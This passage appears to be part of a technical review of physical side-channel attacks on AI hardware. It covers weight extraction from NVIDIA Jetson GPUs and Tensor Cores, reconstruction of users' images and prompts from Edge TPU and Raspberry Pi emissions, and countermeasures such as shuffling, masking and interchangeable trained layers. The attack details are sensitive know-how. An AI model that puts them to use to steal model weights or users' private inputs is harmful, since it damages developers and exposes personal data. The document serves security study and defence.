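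On the Orin Nano, the attack did not recover the biases. An 8-bit network stores them as 32-bit numbers, so each has 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker cannot ignore them, because badly wrong biases can make a copy useless, as probably happened in the GoogleNet simulation by Jap and colleagues. The attacker also needs the biases to calculate the exact inputs to the next layer.

The threat model assumes the attacker can profile the leakage on an identical device, but Horvath and colleagues do not report using two separate boards. They found the leaking moments with networks whose weights they controlled, then attacked other networks, apparently on the same hardware. A real attacker would have to apply what they learned on their own board to the victim's. This may be easier than for a template attack, because CEMA does not compare the victim's signal with stored recordings. The order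 of the sums, a suitable probe position and the approximate timing would have to carry over. The software determines the order, and several positions near the chip worked. The attack could plausibly work across boards, but the paper does not test this.

The attacker must also work out which version of each layer's code TensorRT chose for the victim's network. A product that uses Tensor Cores for the same layer would compute the sums differently.

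### Proposed countermeasures and their cost

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. Horvath and colleagues suggested several other defences but did not measure their overhead on a Jetson. The available overhead figures come from microcontrollers and specially designed circuits.

A metal shield weakens the radiation, and extra electrical activity can mask it. Shielding offers limited protection against an attacker who owns the device and can take it apart. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues expect shielding to work against a distant antenna but consider it difficult to shield against a probe at the chip.

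The code could load the bias into the accumulator at the start instead of adding it at the end. The first total would then depend on both the bias and the first weight, so the attacker would have to guess them together. For 16-bit values between −5 and 5, that makes 35,330², or about 1.2 billion, pairs. At the rate above, an exhaustive search would take one GPU 147 days per kernel, and a layer with 32 kernels would take 1,000 GPUs about five days. The change requires almost no extra computation, but it protects only the start of each kernel, because once the attacker has the right pair, the remaining weights are as exposed as before.

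The device can shuffle a kernel's products, adding them in a new random order on each run. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) states that shuffling multiplies the number of traces needed by p², where p can be read as the number of positions in which an operation may occur. Shuffling nine products would therefore require 81 times as many traces. At the Jetson Nano's collection rate, 10 days would become more than two years. The partial sums would also be hard to predict, because the attacker would no longer know which products had already been added.

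The random order has to stay secret, but the standard shuffling algorithm, Fisher–Yates, can reveal it. The algorithm uses a division whose operands leak, so an attacker can work out the order and rearrange each trace. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again*, by Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), earlier researchers broke shuffled networks by attacking the shuffle. Puškáč and colleagues replaced the division and masked the secret values. On a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, their version took 4 percent longer than ordinary shuffling for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49 percent longer for one of 1,000. These percentages exclude the time that ordinary shuffling itself adds. Their version also needs extra memory equal to twice the size of the largest layer.

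Shuffling may slow a GPU more than a microcontroller, because a GPU's speed depends on loading data in a planned order. Brosch and colleagues point out that shuffling requires operations that do not all happen at once, and they recommend it for accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations in parallel. A GPU performs far more, but each thread still adds its products one after another, and that order can be shuffled. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that shuffling does not change how long activation functions take to run. An attacker could therefore still identify them by their timing.

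**Masking.** The device can split each input x into a random number r and the remainder x − r, then process the two shares separately:

w·r + w·(x − r) = w·x

The attacker knows x but not r, so they cannot predict either product. With 8-bit arithmetic that wraps around at 256, an input of 5 might be split into shares of 200 and 61, which add up to 261 and wrap around to 5. The shares would be different on the next run. The wrap-around makes each share look completely random. Floating-point numbers don't wrap around, so the method suits integer networks better than the 16-bit floating-point networks on the Jetson Nano.

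Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications, and ReLU needs special treatment because it cannot process each share separately. An early masked design for custom hardware took twice as long and needed 2.7 times as many lookup tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA, according to Puškáč and colleagues. A later one that protected the entire network required 5.9 times the circuit area. Accounts of its delay conflict. Puškáč and colleagues give it as 3.5 times, while *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* gives it as 3.5 percent and calls it relatively small. One of them probably confused a factor with a percentage. Neither number applies to a Jetson, because its GPU cannot add circuits to handle the extra work and has to spend more time on it instead.

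An attacker can still try to combine the leakage of both shares, but the correlation then falls to roughly the product of the two separate correlations. If each is 0.01, the combined correlation is about 0.0001, and the 28/ρ² rule gives 2.8 billion traces. Collecting them at 23 traces per second would take almost four years. Masking can be weaker in practice than in theory. Puškáč and colleagues cite an attack that broke a masked neural network through leakage caused by heat.

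Shuffling and masking also need a steady supply of random numbers. *CSI Neural Network* (2018), the preprint of *CSI NN*, describes a true random number generator as having a very high overhead in chip area and performance.

The slides also list a defence specific to GPUs, which is to choose at random which warp runs next. This would move the leak around in time, much as shuffling does, but in units of whole warps. The scheduler is part of the GPU, so NVIDIA would probably have to make this change. NVIDIA is also better placed than its customers to add shuffling or masking, because TensorRT's code is closed. A developer who wanted either would have to write replacement layers and give up some of the speed that people use TensorRT for.

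## NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano: recovering weights from the Tensor Cores

*BarraCUDA* did not cover the GPU's Tensor Cores, which do most of the arithmetic in current models. In March 2026, Horvath and four colleagues published *Kraken*, which they describe as the first attack to recover weights from a network running on Tensor Cores. The target was again the Jetson Orin Nano, but with its GPU at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network, but only with inputs the researchers chose for the purpose.

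### What a Tensor Core computes

A Tensor Core multiplies whole blocks of numbers at a time, while a general-purpose core multiplies only one or a few pairs. Large language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so their software relies heavily on Tensor Cores. NVIDIA lists 32 Tensor Cores and 1,024 general-purpose cores for the 8 GB version of the Orin Nano. NVIDIA also advertises the board for running language models. In its tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, produced up to 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second.

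For the first layer of the test network, TensorRT chose an instruction that multiplies a 16×16 block of inputs by a 16×8 block of weights and adds the products to a 16×8 block of running totals. Each row of inputs comes from a different position of the kernel on the image, and each column of weights belongs to a different kernel. One instruction updates 128 totals and can do up to 2,048 multiplications (16 × 16 × 8). A warp of 32 threads on the general-purpose cores does 128 multiplications per instruction when it uses the four-product instruction for 8-bit weights.

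According to NVIDIA's *Warp-Level MMA Instructions Programming Guide*, all 32 threads of a warp cooperate on each matrix multiply-accumulate (MMA) instruction. They supply the inputs, weights and old totals from their registers, and the new totals return to registers. Horvath and colleagues attack the moment when the new totals overwrite the old ones, so the leak comes from ordinary registers, not from inside the Tensor Cores.

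The attack therefore depends on a particular design. NVIDIA's *tcgen05 MMA Programming Guide* explains that some chips of the later Blackwell generation keep the running totals in a separate Tensor Memory. An attacker would first have to find out whether that memory leaks in the same way.

### Predicting a whole instruction

The power that a GPU draws during a matrix multiplication depends on the numbers it multiplies. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU, drew 67 percent more power on average when multiplying matrices of random values than matrices of the same size with fixed values. That experiment changed entire matrices, whereas an attacker has to find the effect of a single weight.

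On a Tensor Core, *BarraCUDA*'s single-thread model would predict only one of the 128 totals that change together. If every total contributed equally and independently, Brier and colleagues' formula would give a maximum correlation of √(1/128), or about 0.09, even without noise from other parts of the chip.

The warp-level model takes advantage of the 16 rows of inputs. Each weight multiplies one number from every row, so 16 of the 128 totals depend on it. The attacker guesses the weight, calculates all 16 new totals, and adds up the bits that should change:

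P = HD(s_1, s_1′) + HD(s_2, s_2′) + … + HD(s_16, s_16′)

Here s_i is the total for row i before the instruction, s_i′ is the total after it, and HD is the Hamming distance. For example, take three rows instead of 16, with inputs 1, 5 and 7, a true weight of 3, and totals that start at 0. The new totals are 3, 15 and 21, so 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 bits change. A guess of 2 predicts totals of 2, 10 and 14, and therefore only 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bit changes. The rest of the attack is ordinary CEMA.

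By the same formula, predicting 16 of the 128 totals instead of one raises the limit on the correlation from 0.09 to √(16/128), or about 0.35. The other 112 totals are still noise in the model. Quadrupling the correlation cuts the number of traces needed to a sixteenth.

That estimate is optimistic because the noise isn't independent, since the eight kernels in an instruction multiply the same inputs. Brosch and colleagues' attack on an FPGA with eight units failed because the units shared inputs. *Kraken* succeeded with eight kernels, perhaps because the probe did not pick up all their registers equally.

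The GPU's scheduler spreads the leak over several clock cycles, so Horvath and colleagues averaged each trace over a few neighbouring cycles, which made the leak easier to see.

### Combining several moments in a trace

The second improvement in *Kraken*, the higher-order attack, combines two or more moments in a trace at which the chip uses the same weight. For moments x and y, the attacker adds the two warp-level predictions and merges the two measurements into one:

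P_comb = P_x + P_y

t_c = (t_x + t_y)²

The attacker then correlates P_comb with t_c. The researchers tried several ways of combining the measurements and found that squaring the sum worked best. In cryptography, higher-order attacks combine the leakage of several shares to defeat masking. This network had no masking, and the researchers combined measurements to reduce the number of traces needed.

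The benefit of combining separate moments is less certain than that of the warp-level model. The 16 totals in an instruction change at the same moment, so predicting more of them adds signal without adding noise, whereas each separate moment has its own noise. If that noise is independent and equally strong, adding two moments with unrelated inputs leaves the correlation unchanged. But if the predicted bit changes also rise and fall together, the correlation grows by a factor of √2 for two moments and √3 for three, so three moments would need about a third as many traces.

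Two guesses that are nearly tied at one moment may be easier to tell apart at another, when the running totals are different. Squaring could also expose a leak that changes the strength of an oscillating signal but not its average.

Another option is to run CEMA separately at each moment and combine the scores. This should help even when the inputs are unrelated, because each moment counts as an extra measurement. Horvath and colleagues left this approach for later work.

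### How many traces the attack took

The test network had two convolutional layers, each with 32 kernels of 3×3 and 8-bit weights. With one input channel, the first layer has 32 × 9 = 288 weights, and the attack recovered all of them. The researchers located the GPU's streaming multiprocessors by photographing the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon. Every active multiprocessor leaked weights, though not necessarily all of them.

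Horvath and colleagues give two different averages for the warp-level attack in consecutive sentences, first 300,000 traces per weight and then 100,000, without explaining the difference. At 23 traces per second, the rate in the *BarraCUDA* experiments on the Jetson Nano, collecting that many traces would take 3.6 hours or 72 minutes, either of which is manageable for an attacker.

The discrepancy matters more for judging the new model. *BarraCUDA* needed an average of 300,000 traces on the same board, so the new attack needs either a third as many or the same number. Equalling the older result would still be an achievement, since the clock was almost 50 percent faster and Tensor Cores do far more work in parallel. *Kraken* does not test the single-thread and warp-level models on the same traces, so it is unclear how much of the theoretical sixteenfold saving the warp-level model achieves.

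Combining three moments gave the lowest figure, with the key rank for the eighth weight of the first kernel reaching 0 after just over 10,000 traces. This is the result for one favourable weight, not an average. The tenfold drop from 100,000 is also larger than the simple calculation above predicts for three moments, so an unusually strong leak probably accounts for part of it. The researchers say that finding the best spot for the probe matters most, and that only some of the useful moments leak at any one spot.

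### Why the attack needs chosen inputs

Each total can depend on up to 16 weights, because the instruction adds 16 products before it writes the result to a register. An attacker guessing sixteen 8-bit weights at once would face 2^128 combinations. In the first layer of the test network, each instruction loaded only four weights from each kernel, which leaves 2^32 combinations, or 4.3 billion.

As in *BarraCUDA*'s attack on 8-bit weights, setting three of the four inputs to zero cut the search to 256 guesses. The same input reaches eight kernels, so the attacker can recover a weight in each from one set of traces, but still needs at least four sets, one for each of the four positions. Setting only two inputs to zero would reveal two weights at a time, with 65,536 guesses. Horvath and colleagues recommend guessing two together at the start of each kernel anyway, because the correct value of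 the first weight alone may not stand out clearly from wrong guesses. They expect an attack on all four weights without chosen inputs to need more traces.

The second layer would be much harder. If it is an ordinary convolution with 32 input channels, it has 9,216 weights (32 × 32 × 9). TensorRT could then fill all 16 places in the instruction, and the attacker would need images that make the first layer output zeros in 15 of them. The researchers report results only for the first layer.

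An attacker can't freely choose the inputs to even the first layer of a language model. The model replaces each token of the user's text with an embedding, a fixed list of numbers learned in training. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that the researchers also studied, has 128,256 possible tokens, each with an embedding of 2,048 numbers. An attacker can choose the token but can't change individual numbers in its embedding, and so can't set all but one to zero.

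The zeros aren't strictly necessary. In Llama's first layer, each result depends on eight weights. If seven of the eight inputs stay the same in every trace, their products add up to a constant, c, and the result is

s = w·x + c

The attacker can guess w and c together. The constant is a 32-bit number, and Horvath and colleagues count 5,106 plausible values for the weight, which makes about 2.2 × 10^13 pairs, or 2^44. (They give the range for the weight as 10^−10 to 1 in size, which contains 8,520 values in this 16-bit format. A lower limit of 10^−6 gives exactly 5,106.)

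*BarraCUDA* describes 2^44 guesses as practical for an attacker with adequate computing resources. That seems optimistic, because the search must be repeated for every weight. In the paper's experiments, testing 35,330 candidates took six minutes on one GPU. At that rate, an exhaustive search for a single weight would take thousands of years. Using fewer traces would speed it up, and a cleverer search might avoid testing every pair, but the paper demonstrates neither.

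Fixed embeddings are an obstacle here too. The attacker would need many tokens whose embeddings agree in seven places and differ in the eighth, and a vocabulary of 128,256 is unlikely to contain them. The researchers suggest that an attacker could use a laser to force one part of the sum to a constant value, but say this may not be very practical.

### Looking inside the Tensor Core

The alternative is to attack the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, before the chip adds up the products. Horvath and colleagues say that someone attacking a language model would have to do this, and that exactly how the chip calculates these internal sums is unclear.

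Other researchers have published much of the arithmetic. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes how the Tensor Cores in eleven NVIDIA GPUs handle and round numbers. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the steps for 16-bit floating-point numbers on Ampere, the Orin Nano's GPU generation. The Tensor Core multiplies with extra precision, truncates the products, adds them in groups, and finally converts the result to the output format.

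An attacker could use such a model to predict the values inside the chip more accurately. However, these studies infer the arithmetic from outputs, which don't reveal which circuits switch or when. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) finds that the products inside one instruction have no order of their own. *BarraCUDA* relied on the moment when the chip has added one product but not yet the next, so the Tensor Cores may offer no such moment to measure. Outputs reveal even less for 8-bit networks, because integers have the same sum in any order.

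### Stealing only the fine-tuned weights

A thief may not need most of a language model's weights. Many developers start with a public model and adapt it to their own task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheap way to do this, called low-rank adaptation. The developer leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W = W_0 + BA

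If the original matrix, W_0, has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 4, B is 2,048 by 4 and A is 4 by 2,048, so together they contain 16,384 weights, 1/256 as many. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the data a developer must store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker who already has the public model needs only this small addition. *StolenLoRA* (2025) describes another attack on it, which copies image models adapted with LoRA by querying them and training on the answers.

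At *BarraCUDA*'s rate of six minutes per weight, one GPU would take about 48 years to analyse 4.2 million weights, but only 68 days to analyse 16,384. The public model also helps the attacker calculate the inputs to each layer once they have recovered the additions to the layers before it.

But LoRA only reduces the number of weights to recover, not the difficulty of recovering each one. The six-minute estimate depends on testing one weight at a time, which nobody has shown how to do on a language model running on Tensor Cores. At 2^44 guesses per weight, recovering 16,384 weights is as infeasible as recovering 4.2 million. The argument is stronger for adapted image models, because an attacker can control the inputs to at least the first layer.

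Developers can also merge the addition into the original matrix before deployment. Hu and colleagues recommend this because the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. The chip then never uses A or B separately, and almost every weight in the matrix may differ from the public version. *Kraken* describes fine-tuning as changing only a small subset of weights, which doesn't fit a merged model.

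In theory, merging need not increase the attacker's work by much. Four complete rows and four complete columns usually determine the rest of a rank-4 change. For the matrix above, that is 4 × 2,048 + 4 × 2,048 − 16, or 16,368 weights. The attacker would subtract the public weights from the recovered ones to get the changes in those rows and columns, then reconstruct the rest. In practice, the changes may be small compared with the rounding errors in the merged weights, so the attacker would probably need more rows and columns to average out the errors. The researchers did not test the idea on either kind of model.

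### A test at a distance of one metre

The attacks on the Jetson require a probe close to the chip. Horvath and colleagues also tried an antenna 100 cm from the chip, behind a pane of glass, but on a desktop RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B. They treated the GPU's clock signal as a radio carrier whose strength varies slightly with the data.

The researchers collected 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million in total, and averaged the traces for each input. They then attacked one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. For each weight, they assumed the attacker already knew the seven neighbouring weights that contribute to the same result, which left 5,106 candidates. The true weights reached key ranks of 0, 4 and 11.

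A random ordering would put the true value among the first 12 only about once in 425 attempts, so these ranks are good evidence of a leak. However, the three weights are examples, and the researchers do not say how many others they tried. The test identified only one of the three exactly, and a real attacker would not know the seven neighbours. The researchers call the attack's practical use limited. At 25 cm without the glass, 1 million traces gave better results than 2 million had at 100 cm.

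Whether the antenna was in the far field depends on what was radiating. The researchers put the boundary at about 1 cm, using the formula 2D²/λ with the chip's 2.5 cm width for D and a wavelength λ of 12 cm, but they acknowledge that another part may be the source. If a circuit board 30 cm long was radiating, the boundary would be 1.5 metres away, and even the more distant measurement would fall inside it. The measured leak would still be real, but the signal might weaken differently with distance.

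The recordings also showed a separate burst of activity for each token the model generated, which reveals the length of an answer but not its words. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recovered words as well, using a probe held close to a Raspberry Pi 5.

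## Recovering users' images and text from edge devices

Many products run public models, so an attacker who wants a user's data, such as a medical scan or a question to a language model, often already knows the network. But this attacker gets far fewer measurements than one stealing weights. Weights stay the same between runs, so someone stealing them can combine millions of traces, while a user may submit a photograph only once, which leaves a single trace.

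The chip uses the same piece of data many times in one run. A 3×3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time covers each interior pixel nine times, so a first layer with 32 such kernels multiplies that pixel by 288 weights. An attacker who knows the weights can use correlation electromagnetic analysis (CEMA) to recover the pixel, by guessing its value and comparing the predictions with many moments of one trace. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* that this requires precise alignment and a separate analysis for every pixel. If the weights are secret, the attacker must extract them first, which usually requires controlling the inputs.

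Recent attacks mostly avoid these steps. The attacker runs known inputs on a profiling device and trains a neural network to turn a trace directly into an image, a label or a word.

### Images from the Edge TPU

The earliest targets were handwritten digits. *I Know What You See* (2018) describes the first power attack on a convolutional network running on an FPGA. An attacker who could only measure power consumption separated the digit from its blank background, while one who could also profile the accelerator estimated pixel values from power templates. Separating the shape from the background recovers nearly all the content of a handwritten digit but would miss most of the content of a colour photograph.

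In April 2026, Pankner and colleagues, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, presented an attack that reconstructs images from the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Edge TPU. It combines profiled traces, a generative network that produces an image from a trace, and a custom loss function (the measure of error that training minimises). They recovered images from several network architectures running on the chip. The generative network can learn from the combined signal of the thousands of multiplications that the chip performs at once, so such an attack doesn't have to isolate any one of them.

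Three of the four researchers had worked on an earlier attack with the same ingredients, Power2Picture, which reconstructed images from voltage changes inside an FPGA. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, gives its loss function as

loss = MSE(g, o) + MSE(∂g/∂x, ∂o/∂x) + MSE(∂g/∂y, ∂o/∂y)

Here g is the generated image, o is the original, and MSE is the mean squared error. The first term compares the pixels. The other two compare how quickly the brightness changes across and down the image, which discourages blur. If an edge could be in either of two places, a grey smear between them keeps the pixel error moderate in both cases, but the other two terms penalize it because its brightness changes too gradually.

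The researchers scored the recovered images by counting how many the victim's classifier recognised. They also calculated structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

| Images and conditions | Originals recognised | Recovered images recognised | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, second small board at 25 °C | 98.7% | 95.0% | 0.62 |
| Digits, second small board at 70 °C | 98.7% | 94.2% | 0.57 |
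| Digits, second small board, victim's weights retrained | 98.9% | 92.9% | 0.57 |
| Clothing, second small board at 25 °C | 88.0% | 65.0% | 0.38 |
| Digits, larger board, also used for profiling | 98.9% | 67.2% | 0.60 |
| Digits, larger board, not used for profiling | 98.9% | 49.8% | 0.49 |

The attack worked well on a second small board, even when that board was hot, but on the larger model performance fell by 17 percentage points when the board changed. The recognition score also overstates how well the attack recovers images, because a generator that had learned to identify only the digit could draw a typical example and still pass. With faces, the same approach could produce a convincing picture of the wrong person. Liu and colleagues found Power2Picture hard to reproduce on anything more complicated than digits.

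These scores also can't be used to estimate the quality of images recovered from the Edge TPU. Power2Picture used sensors built into the same FPGA as the victim's network, which ran at 50 MHz. The Edge TPU runs at up to 500 MHz, and an attacker can't add sensors to its circuit.

Sensors inside the chip can reveal more than digits. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) reports reconstructing full-colour photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The attack estimates pixel values from power use and then enhances the image with machine learning, so some of the detail may come from the enhancement rather than the chip.

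### A label instead of a picture

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker can often violate someone's privacy without recovering the image, for example by learning which disease a patient's scan shows. Their attack, ScaAR, predicts an image's class from a single trace and requires no knowledge of the network's weights or the chip's design. They tested it on an AMD-Xilinx FPGA running the vendor's confidential accelerator and on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 3, a single-board computer.

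Most experiments used 10,000 traces, one per image, with 1,000 kept for testing. There were ten classes, so guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. On the FPGA, the attack identified 92.8 percent of digits and 89.4 percent of small photographs when the victim's network was ResNet-18. It identified 64.5 percent of larger photographs when the network was SqueezeNet, which is more compact. On the Raspberry Pi, with the small classifier LeNet-5, it identified 96.3 percent of the small photographs.

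That last result is surprisingly good. Liu and colleagues list LeNet-5's own accuracy on these photographs as 72.4 percent, so the attack apparently identified the subject from radiation far more often than the network did from the image. The trace may contain information that the network doesn't use, but 9,000 noisy recordings are not many to learn it from. Alternatively, something unrelated to the computation, such as the board's temperature, may have varied with the class during recording. One control experiment counts against this explanation, because the attack could not predict the images' labels when an untrained network processed them. But that control used a different network and handwritten digits, so it doesn't rule out the explanation for the Raspberry Pi.

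Taking the measurement setup apart and putting it back together lowered the attack's accuracy only from 84.4 to 80.0 percent. Changing the victim's circuit lowered it much more. In *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) built four versions of one network on an FPGA, with the same weights but different types of memory and arithmetic circuit. An attack trained on one version scored about 10 to 15 percent on the others, close to guessing.

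Power2Picture still worked after the victim's design was recompiled, but recompiling only changed where the circuits sat on the chip. Edge TPUs should be easier to attack in this respect, because an attacker can profile another chip with the same circuit. The victim's network and compiler version may still differ, however.

The 2026 experiments also suggest a partial defence for FPGAs. Spreading the computation over more clock cycles cut the attack's accuracy from 50.2 to 26.6 percent, but made the network 13 times slower.

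### The next word in a language model

Liu and colleagues also ran a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5. Using TVLA, they detected a difference between the traces for the tokens "H" and "Sad", the beginnings of "Happiness" and "Sadness". This showed a leak, but they did not recover any words. In October 2026, Alhalawani and colleagues, two of whom had worked on ScaAR, recovered words from Llama 3.2 1B on the same type of board. The model ran on the board's CPU, not on a GPU or an edge accelerator.

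The model generates one token at a time. For each token, the data pass through 16 layers and end up as a hidden state, h, a list of 2,048 numbers. The final step, called the projection, multiplies h by a matrix W with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary:

z = Wh

The result, z, gives every token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. h determines the next token if the software always picks the highest score, or the odds of each token if the software picks at random according to the scores.

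This step is a good target because it takes about 263 million multiplications and lasts 22.5 milliseconds. The matrix stays the same for every token, so differences between traces come from h or from noise. Each number in h is used in 128,256 multiplications, so the attacker has many chances to observe it in a single trace. Because W is public, anyone who recovers h can calculate the scores. When Alhalawani and colleagues hid parts of the recording from their attack, the attack's accuracy depended most on the middle of this step, where the CPU computes the products.

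Their first attack chooses among 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". They recorded 2,415 traces per word and used 70 percent of them for training. They converted each trace into a spectrogram, an image of the strength of each frequency over time, and passed it to an image classifier pretrained on ordinary photographs. The classifier classified 97.2 percent of the test traces correctly, compared with 2 percent for guessing. With only 250 training traces per word, it still reached 89 percent. Networks that used the raw traces never reached 7 percent accuracy.

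This classifier, like the one that told 15 architectures apart on the Jetson Nano, always picks an answer from its list, even when the right one isn't on it. It often gave high-confidence answers for medical words outside the list. An attacker could take that high confidence as a hint that the conversation was about health, without learning the word.

The second attack predicts h itself and multiplies it by W to rank the whole vocabulary. With 2,000 training traces per word, it ranked the right token first in 94.3 percent of cases for the 50 profiled words. Profiling every token that thoroughly would take about 257 million traces, or eight years at one trace per second. To read ordinary text, the attack therefore has to work on words that are not in its training traces.

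The researchers tested 25 such words. The version of the attack that produced the 94.3 percent figure ranked the right token among its top 100 candidates in only 11.8 percent of cases. The hidden states all shared a large component, and the attack had mostly learned to predict that component. Subtracting the average hidden state before training raised the top-100 rate to 28.7 percent. Training the attack to rank the right token above the rest of the vocabulary raised it to 67 percent, with a median rank of 54 for the right token.

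Narrowing 128,256 tokens to 100 leaks a lot of information, but it doesn't identify the word. The version that reached 67 percent put the right token among its first five in 0.0 percent of cases. The candidates can still reveal the subject. For the unseen word "clinic", an intermediate version's candidates included "doctor" and "patient". A second language model might use the surrounding words to choose among the candidates, but the researchers did not test this.

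### From the hidden state to the prompt

The hidden state depends on all the text so far, including the user's prompt. Alhalawani and colleagues ran about 2.7 million prompts through the public model in software and trained another language model to reconstruct prompts from hidden states. This part required no electromagnetic measurements. They then gave the trained model the hidden states that their second attack had predicted from traces.

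Across 1,024 test prompts, the reconstruction contained the exact keyword 88.7 percent of the time. The average similarity in meaning between the original and reconstructed prompts was 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. One prompt, an instruction to say only the words "hello pregnancy", was reconstructed as a request to echo back "hello pregnancy" verbatim. In another case, "sadness" became "sleep".

These figures are weak evidence of how well the method would recover longer, more personal prompts. Nobody has shown that it can reconstruct, for example, a paragraph about a user's symptoms. Every test prompt was a request to repeat "hello" and one more word, and only that word varied. The researchers kept this exact wording out of the training data, but the data included 136,000 artificial prompts made from other templates. A program that always produced the same request would need to recover only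 the last word to do well.

### How the setup helped the attacker

The same fixed wording made the word-recovery tests easier. The prompts made the model reply with exactly two tokens, a lead-in word and then the keyword, so the attacker knew which computation to examine. The model also computes the same hidden state every time the prompt and keyword are the same. The 2,415 traces for "cancer" were therefore repeated recordings of one computation, and the test traces for the 50 profiled words came from repeating computations already recorded in the training set.

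The headline accuracies come from a single prompt template, but in a real conversation the text before "cancer" would vary. Alhalawani and colleagues compared the model's hidden states across 17 templates. States for the same word in different templates had an average similarity of 0.82, against 0.71 for different words in the same template, so the word affected the states only slightly more than the surrounding text did.

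The researchers also fixed the CPU's clock at 1.5 GHz and wrote a custom program that signalled when the final projection began. They used this signal to cut the relevant stretch out of every recording, including the test traces, so the accuracy without it is unknown. They say a real attacker could find the same stretch by pattern matching, which is plausible because the layers and the projection are visible in the trace. But an attacker without access to the victim's software couldn't fix the clock, and a changing clock would stretch or compress the pattern.

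The threat model includes two devices, one for profiling and one belonging to the victim. The researchers describe only one Raspberry Pi 5 and report no test on a second. They acknowledge that conditions would change between recording sessions, and suggest profiling over several sessions to compensate. Losses in the other attacks range from a small one when ScaAR's probe was remounted to 17 points when Power2Picture was tested on a different board, so the effect here is hard to predict.

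### What local processing protects

Companies often present local processing as a privacy feature because the user's data never leave the device. This keeps the data away from the service provider and the network. Alhalawani and colleagues note that even encrypted traffic to a cloud service can reveal information, citing a separate attack that infers a prompt's topic from the size and timing of data packets. Local processing removes that risk but leaves the user exposed to anyone who can get a probe close enough to the device.

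Measuring a device is harder for an attacker who wants a user's data than for one who wants the model's weights, because the probe must be in place while that person is using the device. Stealing the device afterwards is too late, whereas a weight thief can buy the product and measure it at home for weeks. Alhalawani and colleagues held their probe against the underside of the circuit board, directly beneath the processor, which in many products would mean opening the case. A shared terminal in a clinic is a more likely target than a phone in someone's pocket. Liu and colleagues describe an attack using an antenna hidden near a locked phone while it labels stored photographs, but they tested development boards with a near-field probe.

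Many attackers would find it easier to plant malicious software than a probe. Alhalawani and colleagues cite an attack in which a program on the same machine as a language model monitored the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and recovered up to 40 percent of English text from the model.

An attacker who needs only one sensitive fact can use a much less accurate reconstruction, but rare facts are hard to establish. For example, an attack might correctly tell whether a scan shows a certain disease 95 percent of the time, for both healthy and ill patients. If one patient in 100 has the disease, the attack will flag about six of every 100 patients, and about five of those six will be healthy. The tests on ten image classes and 50 keywords used roughly equal numbers of examples for each class and keyword, so their accuracy figures don't reflect this effect.

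## Reducing leakage on Edge TPUs already sold

Someone who deploys a network on an Edge TPU controls only the network and its input data, and cannot change how the chip does its arithmetic. *No TPU Left Behind*, which researchers at North Carolina State University circulated in 2025 and revised in 2026, describes a defence that works within those limits by changing how developers train the network. Three of the four researchers had also worked on *TPUXtract*.

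### Why the usual defences need a different chip

Masking would require the chip to process random shares of each value separately. Coral's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU* states that the chip supports only fully 8-bit models compiled for it, so a developer cannot add instructions for masked arithmetic. The chip also rescales each layer's results to 8 bits, and the rounding breaks the exact sums that masking depends on.

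Shuffling requires control over the order of the multiplications, but the Edge TPU performs thousands of them at once, in an order the compiler and circuit determine. Other defences use special logic that can't be added to a finished chip. In dual-rail precharge logic, for example, every wire has a partner that carries the opposite value, so the same number of wires switch whatever the data.

Designers who can still change the hardware have better options. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) modifies an open-source processor core to run a loop's repetitions in random order. This needs a new circuit to generate the order, new instructions to use it and a modified compiler. Narkthong and Xu ran CEMA on a sum of 16 products on an FPGA, using up to a million traces. On the original core, each weight took between 22 and about 1,100 traces to recover. On the modified core, an attacker who had to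 build on their own earlier results recovered only the first weight. The modified system needed 4 to 6 percent more lookup tables and ran at almost the same speed. Devices already sold can't use this defense because their processors lack the new circuit.

### Training interchangeable layers

The defence in *No TPU Left Behind* varies the weights between runs. The developer trains several versions of each layer, and each run uses one randomly chosen version of each. With two versions of each of ten layers, the chip can run 2^10 (1,024) different networks, although the developer stores only 20 sets of weights.

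Training makes the same random choices so that any version of one layer works with any version of the next. For each small batch of training images, the program picks one version of every layer, runs the images through that combination, and updates only its weights.

The versions could still end up with similar weights, which would leak in similar ways. To prevent this, the researchers added a diversity term to the loss function:

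loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the similarities between versions of the same layer)

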